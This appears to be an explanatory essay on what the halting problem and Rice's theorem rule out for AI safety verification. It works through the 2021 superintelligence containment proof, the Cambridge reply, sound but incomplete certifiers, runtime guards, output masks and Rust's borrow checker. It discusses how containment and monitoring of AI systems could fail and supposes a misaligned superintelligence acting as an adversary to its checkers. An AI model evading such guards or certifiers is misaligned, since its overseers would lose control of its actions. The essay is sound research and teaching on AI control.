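# What computability theory still rules out in AI safety: no universal safety checker

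## The 2021 containment proof and the objection that it proves too much

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer given unlimited time and memory. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether a run will ever finish. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Some researchers have since applied both results to artificial intelligence and concluded that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is safe. Critics answer that the same reasoning would stop engineers from proving anything about any software, yet engineers routinely prove things about software. The critics are right about that, but the theorems are still true, so the remaining question is what they rule out in AI safety.

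The best-known version of the pessimistic case is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, a short paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. It argued that total containment of a superintelligence (a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest humans) is impossible in principle because of limits inherent in computing. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had already circulated the proof as a preprint under the same title, with the same steps and key assumption. The press picked up the journal version, often reporting that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences.

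### Programs, checkers and specifications

Here, a program is any system whose code or weights fix its behaviour, including an AI model. Theorists usually represent programs as Turing machines, which are imaginary devices that follow a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine, plus an input, and reproduces what that machine would do. An ordinary computer running a Python interpreter can do the same, within the limits of its memory.

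Before anyone can check a program, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proofs below use a very simple specification, which forbids a single act that anyone could recognise as one step of the run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a gatekeeper who reads a program and must work out whether it will ever open the safe. The program is unsafe if it ever opens the safe and safe otherwise, regardless of what else it does.

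A checker is a procedure that takes a program and always answers "safe" or "unsafe". A universal checker would answer correctly for every possible program. A certifier has an easier task because it can either declare a program safe or give no answer. It is sound if it never declares an unsafe program safe, and complete if it declares every safe program safe. A certifier that never gives an answer is sound, and one that declares every program safe is complete, but it is hard to build one that is both.

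### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. It is undecidable, which means no procedure answers it correctly for every program and input.

Suppose a procedure H takes any program P and input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt". Then we can build a program G that takes the text of a program n and runs H on the pair (n, n) to check whether n halts when given its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", G loops forever. If H outputs "does not halt", G stops. When G runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs for that case. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so no such H exists.

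The proof holds however sophisticated H is. It also shows how to construct, from any candidate H, a particular program that H misjudges.

Rice's theorem generalises this from halting to semantic properties. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as squaring its input, rather than how its code is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives "has at most 100 states" as an example of a structural property that anyone can decide by inspection. Under Rice's theorem, every semantic property is undecidable unless it is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

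The proof starts with a semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose the program that loops forever on every input lacks it (if not, the same argument works with the opposite property), and let B be a program that has it. For any machine T and input I, we can write a new program that, on input x, first runs T on I, discards the result, and then does whatever B does on x. If T halts on I, the new program behaves exactly like B, so it has the property. If T never halts on I, the new program loops forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could always tell whether a program has the property could therefore solve the halting problem.

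Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad, as the example of counting states shows. This error does not affect their main proof, which does not use the theorem.

### How the containment proof works

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the run if the result is TRUE and allows it if FALSE. Harm is therefore a checker, and the proof is entirely about Harm.

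The central device is a two-line program called HaltHarm. Its input is a Turing machine T and an input I for that machine.

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() is an explicit instruction that harms people and takes a finite time. The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes and is always right.
2. Pick any T and I, and run Harm on the program HaltHarm with the input (T, I).
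3. T is cut off from the outside world, so the first line of HaltHarm hurts nobody. The second line does, and the run reaches it exactly when T halts on I.
4. So Harm returns TRUE if T halts on I, and FALSE if T runs forever.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm solves the halting problem. Nothing can, and so Harm does not exist.

The proof follows the pattern behind Rice's theorem, with an act of harm in place of B. Computer scientists had used this pattern on security questions decades earlier. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, list among the forerunners Cohen's proof that no algorithm decides whether a program is a computer virus, and Harrison and colleagues' proof that access rights in an operating system are undecidable under weak assumptions.

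Rice's theorem concerns the function from inputs to outputs that a program computes, but whether an output hurts anyone depends on what the machine is connected to. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) built a separate formalism for traits of machines such as being contained or moral, and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait. HaltHarm avoids this difficulty by treating harm as an instruction, a single recognisable step, so it does not cover harms that nobody can identify in that way.

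Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Because of that last condition, the theorem excludes only computable strategies that block all the harmful runs and none of the harmless ones. It does not exclude a strategy that blocks every run, which is computable and lets no harm through. Alfonseca and colleagues also write that any solution to the harming problem must simulate the run in isolation. The proof never uses this claim, and it is false in easy cases. If a program contains no harmful instruction, one can tell without running it that it will not execute one.

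### From arbitrary programs to superintelligence

So far the theorem concerns arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the program R of a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, that the possible states of the world D include every input a universal machine can run, and that R's language contains at least one operation like HarmHumans(). They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

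A computer scientist's natural reaction is to look for a restricted class of programs that is possible or easier to check. "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" acknowledges this approach and mentions formal verification, the mathematical discipline of proving that programs meet their specifications, and its use in train scheduling. But the paper argues that restricted classes of programs and inputs "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". The machines it considers run on languages that can express any computation, have powerful sensors and take the whole state of the world as input. According to the paper, this is unavoidable if such machines are to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

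This is the weakest step in the paper. It is a claim about what useful AI would have to look like, and no theorem backs it. All the paper's practical pessimism depends on this claim, because without it the result does not rule out building very capable systems within some class that people can check.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" makes narrower claims elsewhere than its title suggests. It points out that people can still predict whether some programs halt, even though the undecidability of halting means that nobody can do so for all programs. It also notes that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee against catastrophe, confident for practical purposes that these are not the troublesome cases, but it expresses doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. Finally, it allows for approximate solutions, whose error rate can be made arbitrarily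 small but never zero. That limit applies to checkers, which must always answer, but not to certifiers, which can avoid errors by giving no answer.

### The Cambridge reply

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, replied to the proof on 25 February 2021. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* centres on a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. An argument much like the containment proof would seem to show that all programs are unpredictable, including this one, yet anyone who reads its code knows what it will do. In the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a co-author of the reply objected that this type of reasoning "proves too much". It would imply that nobody can establish any property of any program, which is false.

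The proof has no faulty step. If we replace HarmHumans() in HaltHarm with an instruction to print "hello", the same five steps show that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will print "hello". But we can still know what a one-line program that prints "hello" will do. So the objection doesn't affect the theorem, but it refutes the inference people draw from it, that because no procedure works for all programs, nobody can know about a particular one.

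CSER makes the same distinction between arbitrary and particular programs, using an analogy from mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers are like someone with one statement to prove, and they usually get to choose the statement. *Design, Implement and Verify*, a forum post that starts from the view that the friendliness of an AI is undecidable, similarly argues that developers build a program along with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to prove that it does what they want. A commenter there gives the example of a program that adds two numbers correctly if and only if some machine T runs forever. It may be impossible to tell whether this program is correct, but someone building a calculator needs only one program that adds, and can write it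 so that the proof is easy.

CSER says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Pérez-Acle has some evidence for this from simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to refer to themselves, where the obstruction arose in adversarial cases rather than typical ones. Random programs are not much like AI models, though, and a worried reader will say that a misaligned superintelligence would be an adversary. But a gatekeeper can still reject a program simply because it is obscure, since the theorem applies only to a gatekeeper that has promised to approve every safe program.

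CSER's reply also addresses the added assumption. It accepts that a system which runs arbitrary programs as subroutines, in an unpredictable manner, would bring the halting problem back, but answers that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not do this. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that although people could carry out any program by hand, hardly anyone concludes that people are unpredictable in principle.

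Since then, developers have mostly done the opposite. The AI agents of 2026 write and run code, often without a person watching, and Franco and Gershenson base their whole argument on this. Their agent is a fixed language model coupled to a general computing device, and it inherits the halting problem of the tools it uses. Restricting the agent to approved tools does not remove the problem if one of them is a code interpreter, because the agent can pass a dangerous program to the interpreter as data. The Centre's way out is therefore open in principle, but developers would have to give up a capability they currently sell.

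An agent with an interpreter may still be provably safe. The 2021 proof needs two assumptions, that the agent can simulate any machine and that a harmful operation is available to it. An interpreter that can run any code is therefore safe if a barrier keeps that code from performing the harmful operation. Someone has to prove that the barrier holds, but that is a question about one particular piece of software.

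CSER adds that refuting the claim that prediction is impossible in principle does not make AI systems predictable in practice. They can be very complex and have unintended consequences, which CSER calls a great potential source of risk. People who quote the reply tend to omit this caveat.

### "For every" and "there is"

Most of the confusion in this debate comes down to the order of two phrases. The theorem has this form:

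*For every checker C there is a program P such that C is wrong about P.*

Many readers take away something much stronger:

*There is a program P such that every checker C is wrong about P.*

Franco and Gershenson prove the true statement directly. For any checker C, they construct a program P that obtains a copy of its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees is possible, and runs C on it. P then commits the forbidden act if C outputs "safe" and does something harmless if C outputs "unsafe", so C is wrong about P.

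But P was built to defeat C specifically, and other checkers may judge it correctly. C always finishes, since it is a checker, so P soon gets C's verdict and then either does harm or doesn't. A second checker that runs P in isolation and watches what it does will judge it correctly. Another program, built the same way as P, defeats the second checker, and so on without end.

The stronger statement, that there is one program on which every checker fails, is false. A given program on a given input either commits the forbidden act at some point or never does. If one checker always outputs "safe" and another always outputs "unsafe", one of them is correct about that program and input. The same reasoning shows that no single yes-or-no question is undecidable in the technical sense.

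A checker can give the right verdict without anyone knowing that it is right. Pérez-Acle's example uses Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes and was still open when he wrote in November 2026. Consider a program that goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it ever finds an even number that is not such a sum. The program is a few lines long and anybody can read it. It is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It will pass every test with a time limit, since no counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18. One of the two stupid checkers has the right verdict, but nobody knows which. If someone proves the conjecture, the program can be certified as safe. The halting problem does not rule out such a proof or guarantee that there is one.

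Harm can be undecidable even for what the critics call "a particular program" if its input varies. In the 2021 proof, the program R is always HaltHarm and only the input (T, I) changes, yet no procedure can tell for every input whether the run will be harmful. Franco and Gershenson prove the same for a fixed agent and its prompts. The argument from the two stupid checkers works for a single yes-or-no question, but not for the infinitely many questions that a fixed program raises across its inputs. This matters for any filter that must classify each request to a deployed model as it arrives.

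But the result matters less for deciding whether to deploy a program at all. HaltHarm harms people whenever it is given a machine that halts on its input, so no reviewer would approve it. Sorting its safe inputs from its harmful ones is undecidable, but a developer who needs to do that has already accepted a program whose second line tells it to harm people.

Even the strongest recent statements of the pessimistic case don't rule out verifying particular programs. Gumbau Mezquita argues that better engineering will never produce AI that is both truly general and certifiably safe over time. The paper accepts that someone could verify one fixed system at one instant, and attributes the impossibility to what the system may become next.

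Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle run any program until the program either performs the forbidden action or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself. This makes the problem decidable, but a universal checker is still impractical. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m states, and Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^m steps for some programs.

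### Three limits for the cases to test

What remains after the objection is narrower than the title of the 2021 paper, but it is not nothing. It comes to three claims.

1. There is no universal checker. This is a theorem, and no advance in AI or in verification will overturn it. What actual cases can show is whether anyone who builds, proves or releases a system ever needed one.

2. Anyone who wants verdicts that are never wrong must restrict the class of programs or accept incompleteness. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, choose restriction, and would build only systems whose architecture guarantees that they halt. A sound certifier for all programs is also possible, but it will stay silent about some safe ones. How much this costs depends on whether the systems people want fall inside the class, or among the programs that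 get a certificate. The 2021 authors assumed that a superintelligence would not, and the cases can put that to the test.

3. The specification comes from outside. Alfonseca and colleagues simply give themselves an instruction called HarmHumans(), and Franco and Gershenson simply assume that they have an example of a dangerous program. The latter are frank about why: Alice may call a program safe if it damages Bob and spares her, and the two of them may agree on a program that hurts Eve without their noticing. This limit owes nothing to Turing, and it would remain if the halting problem had a solution. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, and somebody still has to decide whether the specification covers the harm they are worried about. If the claim matters in practice, there should be verified systems that went wrong in exactly the places that their specifications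 left out.

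## Why a certifier that is never wrong must miss safe programs

The 2021 proof is about checkers. A certifier has more freedom, because it may give no answer and may search without a time limit. The obvious design is a search for proofs. A formal proof is a finite text, and a simple program can confirm that each line follows from the lines before it. So a certifier can go through all possible texts in order of length and declare P safe when it finds a valid proof that P never commits the forbidden act. If no such proof exists, the search goes on forever. A certifier like this is sound as long as its axioms are true, but no sound certifier is complete, even with unlimited time.

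### Searching finds harm but not safety

Detecting unsafe programs is easier than certifying safe ones. We number the possible inputs and run P in isolation on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on. If P ever performs the forbidden act on any input, we will eventually see it. Interleaving this search over all programs gives a procedure that prints only unsafe programs and eventually prints every one of them.

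Finding nothing after a billion steps of the search proves very little, since the unsafe act may come at the next step. To confirm safety, we would want a second procedure, L, that prints only safe programs and eventually prints every one of them. L cannot exist, because we could use it to solve the halting problem.

For any machine T and input I, let S be the HaltHarm program with T and I written into it, so that S is safe exactly when T never halts on I. We can determine whether T halts on I by running T on I and L in alternating steps. If T halts, we see it halt. If T never halts, S is safe and L eventually prints S.

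The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the general rule behind this step. If a computable translation turns members of a set A into members of a set B, and non-members into non-members, then any procedure that lists B can be used to list A. Here the translation turns the pair (T, I) into S. No procedure lists the pairs that run forever, so none lists the safe programs.

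A certifier that was both sound and complete would give us L, since we could run it on all programs in parallel and print the ones it approves. So every sound certifier misses some safe program. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add those by hand and make it complete.

### A program that waits for its own certificate

The proof above doesn't point to any particular missed program, but we can write one. Let C be a sound certifier.

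```
d(x):
    run C on the text of d, for as long as it takes
    if C declares d safe:
        ForbiddenAct()
```

Kleene's recursion theorem again lets d obtain its own text and run C on it. If C declares d safe, d commits the act, so d is unsafe and C was wrong. A sound C therefore never declares d safe. If C runs forever, so does d, and if C stops without declaring d safe, d ends. In both cases d never commits the act, so d is a safe program that C fails to certify.

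The closest published construction is in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025). They consider an AI system that either answers a question or abstains. They call it accurate if it never answers wrongly, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Their basic program asks the system whether the program itself always halts, then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops otherwise. Anyone who trusts the system can prove in a few lines that the program halts, but if the system answered yes, it would be wrong. They conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and "human-level" at once. Their definition of "human-level" is very demanding, because the system must be able to solve every instance for which a human has a proof, so one contrived miss disqualifies it.

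They also prove a version about programs that enter harmful states, but they assume that the system always stops. That assumption is unnecessary for program d, because waiting forever does no harm.

The argument we have just followed assumes that C is sound. If C could prove this from its own axioms, it could complete the argument and approve d, and d would then commit the act. So a sound certifier of this kind cannot prove its own soundness, which is why C cannot follow the argument itself. This is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a consistent formal system that contains arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. We know that d is safe only to the extent that we know C is sound, and we have to learn that from a source other than C. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded from Gödel's work that human insight exceeds any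 machine. Panigrahy and Sharan make no such claim, and mention the standard objection that people cannot be certain of their own soundness either.

The obvious repair is to add d to the list of approved programs. The new certifier, C′, is still sound because d is safe, and d consults C, so the change doesn't affect what d does. But we can now write d′, a safe program that waits for the approval of C′, and C′ misses it. As Panigrahy and Sharan point out, every such extension leaves another safe program unapproved. A procedure that adds d, d′, d″ and so on without end is itself a single certifier, so it also misses a safe program that waits for its approval. Logicians call the set of safe programs productive, which means that some mechanical method turns any procedure that lists only safe programs into a safe program that the procedure leaves out.

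Panigrahy and Sharan show that this limit still holds when accuracy is relaxed to calibration, which requires only that the probability with which the system answers "halts" be within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. For every calibrated system that always stops, they construct a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains.

The paper also gives a version with a time limit, which is closer to how anyone would run a certifier. For any number of steps N, one can write a program that asks the system whether the program itself will run for more than N steps, and halts at once if the answer is yes. If the system answered yes much before step N, the program would halt before the limit and the answer would be wrong. An accurate system therefore has to run for almost N steps or abstain, although a person who trusts the system to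 be accurate can prove the right answer in a few lines.

### The same behaviour in another text

Program d does nothing that anyone could observe, forever. So does this one:

```
loop(x):
    repeat forever: do nothing
```

Any reasonable certifier approves the loop immediately. C therefore approves the loop but misses the other program, even though the two behave identically on every input. C has missed only a particular way of writing the program, and anyone who wants its behaviour can use the certified loop instead.

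This is true of every safe program, at least while the forbidden act is a single recognisable step. Take any program P and wrap it:

```
guarded_P(x):
    simulate P on x, one step at a time
    before each step: if it is ForbiddenAct(), stop
```

One short proof shows that every program of this form is safe, whatever P is. If P is already safe, the guard never fires and the wrapped program does what P does, only more slowly. The proof doesn't depend on whether the guard will ever fire, which is undecidable. So although the certifier must fail to certify some safe programs, it can still certify a wrapped version of each one that behaves the same way.

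For simple forbidden acts like these, Gumbau Mezquita is wrong that certification cannot be both general and lasting. The guard works like the barrier around a code interpreter, and its short certificate holds even for a program that rewrites itself, as long as the program cannot rewrite the guard.

The guard works only if the forbidden act can be recognised before it happens and stopping the program is harmless. Stopping an aircraft's autopilot in flight, for example, is not harmless.

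The trick also fails for some other properties, including halting. A guard can cut a program off after a fixed time, but this changes the output of some programs that would have halted on their own. For halting, the certifier misses some functions however they are programmed, as the general form of Panigrahy and Sharan's program shows. That program takes as inputs another program P and a record of a run of the certifier. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, it runs P on the same pair of inputs and returns something different from P's result. It therefore differs from every approved program on at least one input, so no rewritten version that computes the same function can get a certificate from that certifier. Developers who insist on a proof of halting have to give up some functions altogether, unlike those who insist only that a recognisable act never happens.

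### Hasan's complexity threshold

Program d is contrived, and a reader may suspect that the real trouble lies with large, complicated systems. Hasan claims to prove something like this in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (April 2026). The paper encodes a single interaction with an AI system as a string x, which contains the input, the output and the policy that the output must satisfy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is low for a million zeros and high for a million coin tosses. The verifier is a fixed formal theory that proves only true statements. According to the abstract, such a verifier cannot certify compliant instances whose complexity exceeds some threshold.

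The theorem itself says that, for all sufficiently large n, the theory proves no statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n". The proof is short:

1. Suppose the theory does prove such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. Write a program that goes through the theory's proofs until it finds one of these statements, and then prints the x in it.
3. This program consists of a fixed part of length c and the number n, which takes about log n digits to write down. So K(x) is at most about c + log n.
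4. But the theory proved that K(x) > n, and it proves only true statements. For large n, c + log n is smaller than n, which is a contradiction.

The proof does not depend on the words "x complies with the policy". Removing them leaves Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem that a fixed theory cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds a certain bound. Hasan's corollary is that no verifier can certify all the compliant instances above any given level of complexity. That corollary would require the theory to be unable to prove the statement "x complies" alone, and the argument does not show this.

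The corollary is also false for ordinary policies. Suppose the policy is that a car must never be commanded to exceed 50 km/h, the input is a camera image full of random noise, and the output is "30 km/h". The noise makes the string x extremely complex, but a verifier only has to check the commanded speed. This case also satisfies Hasan's one extra assumption, that compliant strings make up at least some fixed share of all strings at infinitely many lengths, since the image can be anything. More generally, if a computer can evaluate the policy for a given input and output, a theory that can prove each step of a computation can prove every true instance. Hasan's own examples, such as collision avoidance and minimum stopping distance, are policies of this kind once someone has stated them precisely.

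Incompleteness returns if the policy depends on an undecidable question, such as whether the code that an AI system has just written will ever perform some act. It then comes from the halting problem and has little to do with complexity, since program d is only a few lines longer than its certifier.

Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This can save the verifier a long search, but it cannot supply a proof where the theory has none. A guard between a model and the brakes needs the same proof whatever the model's weights are, so a complexity threshold is less worrying than it sounds, even though the weights of a large model are surely a very complex string.

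### How common the missed programs are

The theorem gives no proportion. It guarantees infinitely many missed programs, but those could all be copies of d with useless lines added.

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, have what at first seems the most encouraging result. They consider Turing machines whose tape has a left end and extends forever to the right. A machine with n states has a table of 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol (0 or 1), and each entry gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. Their procedure runs the machine for at most n steps. It gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off the left end of the tape before entering any state twice, and otherwise gives no answer. Its answers are never wrong, and the share of machines it settles approaches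 100% as n grows.

The procedure settles nearly all programs because nearly all of them run off the end of the tape before doing anything interesting. As long as a randomly chosen machine keeps entering new states, each move is like a coin toss between left and right. A random walk that starts at the end of a one-way tape will eventually step off it with probability one, and a machine with many states usually does so before it repeats any of them.

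The argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, because there is no end to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. They can prove only a much weaker result for every kind of tape. About 13.5% (1/e²) of large machines have no table entry that leads to the halting state, so it is easy to see that they never halt. In 2015, it was still an open question whether some procedure can decide halting for almost all machines with two-way tapes (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, 2015).

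Those three also proved a contrasting result about languages into which one can translate programs from any other language, making them at most a fixed number of characters longer. For each such language, there is a fixed share of long programs, greater than zero, that every never-wrong procedure for halting must leave unsettled. A short prefix can switch such a language into any other, including one full of hard cases, and if the prefix is k bits long, roughly one program in 2^k begins with it. A procedure can confirm that a program halts by running it, so the unsettled programs can be limited to those that run forever without any certificate to show it. If halting is the forbidden act, these are the safe programs that a sound certifier misses.

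So the share depends on the notation. It can be close to zero in one language, while in another no certifier can get it below a fixed minimum. Hamkins and Miasnikov make the same point about C++. If texts with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, then almost every program does nothing. None of these figures describes the programs people write, because people don't write programs at random. To learn about those programs, we have to look at certifiers in daily use.

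### Type checkers

Millions of programmers work with a sound, incomplete certifier every day. A type checker is the part of a compiler that rejects a program if some operation might meet the wrong kind of data. Here is a harmless program that a typical one rejects:

```
if 1 = 1 then x := 5 else x := "five"
print x + 1
```

The program always prints 6. But the type checker doesn't work out which branch will run, so it has to allow for x being a word.

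The programming language Rust has an unusually strict checker of this sort, the borrow checker, which prevents a large class of memory errors. Its main rule is that at any moment a piece of data may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it. *RefCell&lt;T&gt; and the Interior Mutability Pattern*, a chapter of Rust's introductory manual, the Rust Book, says that the compiler may reject a correct program and uses the halting problem to explain why. The chapter says Rust errs on this side because nobody could rely on the compiler's guarantees if it accepted an incorrect program, whereas if it rejects a correct one, "the programmer will be inconvenienced, but nothing catastrophic can occur".

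The missed programs are not always exotic. A very common task is to look up an entry in a table and to create it if it is missing:

```
get_or_create(table, key):
    entry := find(table, key)      # a reference into the table
    if entry exists: return entry
    insert(table, key, default)    # needs sole access to the table
    return find(table, key)
```

This is harmless, because the insertion happens only when the first search found nothing, so no reference into the table remains. The standard borrow checker nevertheless rejects the direct Rust version. Because one branch returns the reference, the checker treats it as alive throughout the function, even in the branch where there isn't one. *Enabling the next iteration of the borrow checker on nightly* (Huey, 2026) announced a new checker that follows each branch separately and accepts the program. The Rust team switched it on in the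 compiler's test builds in August 2026 and planned to release it generally by the end of the year.

The new checker is also incomplete. It rejects a harmless loop that walks down a linked list, although an older experimental version accepted that loop. The older version was too slow to release, and it rejects some programs that the new one accepts. The new checker does at least as much work as the standard one on every program. The slowdown was small for nearly all of the 10,000 most popular Rust packages, and the worst case the team found elsewhere took two to three times as long.

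This is a practical example of the step from C to C′, except that the team chose what to add based on how often programmers ran into it. Huey writes that the new checker solves the most common problems and that the team has no concrete plans to extend it. They know it still rejects programs they would like to accept, but they have decided that other work matters more. Their decision is better evidence of how much incompleteness matters in practice than any result on random Turing machines, although it comes from a setting where programmers can usually rewrite a rejected function in a few minutes.

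A real checker can also be unsound. The Rust Project listed a soundness bug among the problems to fix before releasing the new checker. By August, Huey knew of no remaining problems, but asked testers to watch for unsoundness the team had not thought of.

Programmers who are sure that a rejected program is correct have two further options. They can mark part of the code as unsafe and take responsibility for following the rules there. Or they can use a RefCell, a container that checks the borrowing rules while the program runs and halts the program if it breaks them, much like the guard above. The Rust Book recommends RefCell when the programmer is sure that the code follows the rules but the compiler cannot confirm it. The program then runs slightly slower, and mistakes may come to light only once it is in use. People who train AI models are in a harder position than Rust programmers because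 they cannot go through the weights line by line and rewrite whatever a certifier has failed to approve, but they can still put a guard around the model.

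## Admitting only AI systems that always halt or that limit their own rewriting

Developers can also decide in advance which programs to admit. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025, first released as a 2024 preprint), Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose admitting only systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this is not enough, because an advanced system will rewrite itself, and that only a system that has stopped changing can keep its certificate. Both papers draw overly broad conclusions from correct theorems, but each also contains a restriction that works.

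### The judge function

Melo and colleagues treat an AI model as a program M that takes an input i and returns an output o. A judge function J takes both and returns True if the output is acceptable for that input, and False otherwise. They call the model aligned if J accepts its output on every input. J must reject at least one pair of input and output, and accept at least one output for every input. J is an executable specification, and they assume that somebody has already written it, though they call writing it the main practical difficulty.

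J examines finished outputs, so a model that runs forever gives it nothing to examine. This is why they care about halting.

The proposed method builds aligned systems from a finite set of parts proved to have some property, combining them only by operations proved to preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and the record of its construction serves as the proof. There are infinitely many such systems, and a procedure can list them. One example is an ordinary neural network, which consists of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Each of these takes a fixed time, so any finite stack of layers halts.

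Stacking components this way preserves halting, but it may not preserve a judge's approval. Suppose J accepts a new thermostat setting if it differs from the old one by at most one degree. Two components that each pass this test can together move the setting by two degrees and fail it. If J instead requires the output to match the input text except for comments, two passing components in a row also pass. The method therefore depends on finding useful operations that preserve the particular judge's approval, and nothing guarantees that they exist.

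### Checking every input

If the model always halts and its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, we can also check it without understanding how it works, by running it on all 2^L possible inputs and applying J to each result. Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment is then "decidable, though intractable".

For L = 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 inputs. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years, and a billion such computers would need 40,000 years. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit. The same billion computers would reach it in two weeks, but it covers inputs of only ten characters. For neural networks, they mention a quicker method that checks each region in which the network behaves linearly instead of each input.

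They also make a much broader claim, that guaranteeing halting makes the other non-trivial properties of a system decidable too, especially its alignment. The exhaustive check relied on two facts: every run ends, and there are finitely many inputs. The broader claim drops the second one, and without it the claim is false. Take any machine T and input I, and write this program:

```
f(n):
    run T on I for n steps
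    if T has halted by then: return 1
    return 0
```

For any program T and input I, we can write a program f that, given a number n, runs T on I for n steps and outputs 1 if T has halted and 0 otherwise. This program always halts because it runs T for only n steps. If the judge accepts 0 and rejects 1, f is aligned exactly when T never halts on I. A checker that could decide whether any always-halting program is aligned would therefore solve the halting problem.

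Certifiers do no better. Let C be a sound certifier, and consider the following program.

```
e(n):
    run C on the text of e for n steps
    if C has declared e safe by then:
        ForbiddenAct()
```

Program e is program d with a time limit, and the same argument applies. If C declared e safe after k steps, e would commit the forbidden act on input k. A sound C therefore never declares e safe, and so e never commits the act. Program d could run forever, but e always halts, so running forever can't be the reason C fails to certify it.

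Limiting the number of steps does restore decidability if the limit is the same for all inputs. A program that stops after 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 symbols, so only finitely many cases matter, however long the inputs are. The judge needs a limit too, because otherwise the search in f could be moved into the judge. Program e has no such limit, because it runs longer for larger n. Deployed models do have limits on how much they read and write, so the claim is true of them, with the drawback we have just worked out.

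### Replacing rejected outputs

Melo and colleagues have a better idea than the exhaustive check, which is to put the judge inside the system:

```
masked_M(i):
    o := M(i)
    if J(i, o) is True: return o
    return some output that J accepts for i
```

One short proof shows that J accepts everything this program returns, whatever M is, as long as M and J both halt. The proof doesn't require checking all 2^L inputs or understanding M. The program can always carry out its last line, because J accepts at least one output for each input, and in the worst case the program can try all outputs in order until it finds one.

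This mask resembles the guard from the previous section, which stopped a program just before a forbidden act, but the mask also supplies a substitute for the act. That helps where stopping is dangerous, as with the autopilot, provided the judge can recognise a safe command, such as holding the present course, in time. Melo and colleagues give a lower-stakes example. A model that scores how likely an image is to show a cat may return 1.3, which is not a valid probability, and the mask replaces it with a number between 0 and 1.

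Masking a model adds the time needed to run J on every output and reduces accuracy whenever the mask returns a substitute. The loss of accuracy can be severe. If the model never produces an acceptable answer, the masked system is perfectly aligned but always returns the substitute.

According to Melo and colleagues, the closest thing to such a mask in current use is Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters that block a language model's harmful outputs. The filters are themselves trained models, so a proof about the mask would show only that no output they flag gets through, which is a much weaker guarantee than that no harmful output does.

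### Agents that run in loops

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally stops when it produces a special end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so developers also cap the number of tokens. An agent puts the model inside an outer loop, where it acts, reads the result and acts again. The cap on a single answer doesn't limit the number of rounds. Some methods deliberately make a model run longer. Melo and colleagues describe one for reasoning models that suppresses the end-of-thinking marker and inserts the word "Wait", so that the model keeps thinking.

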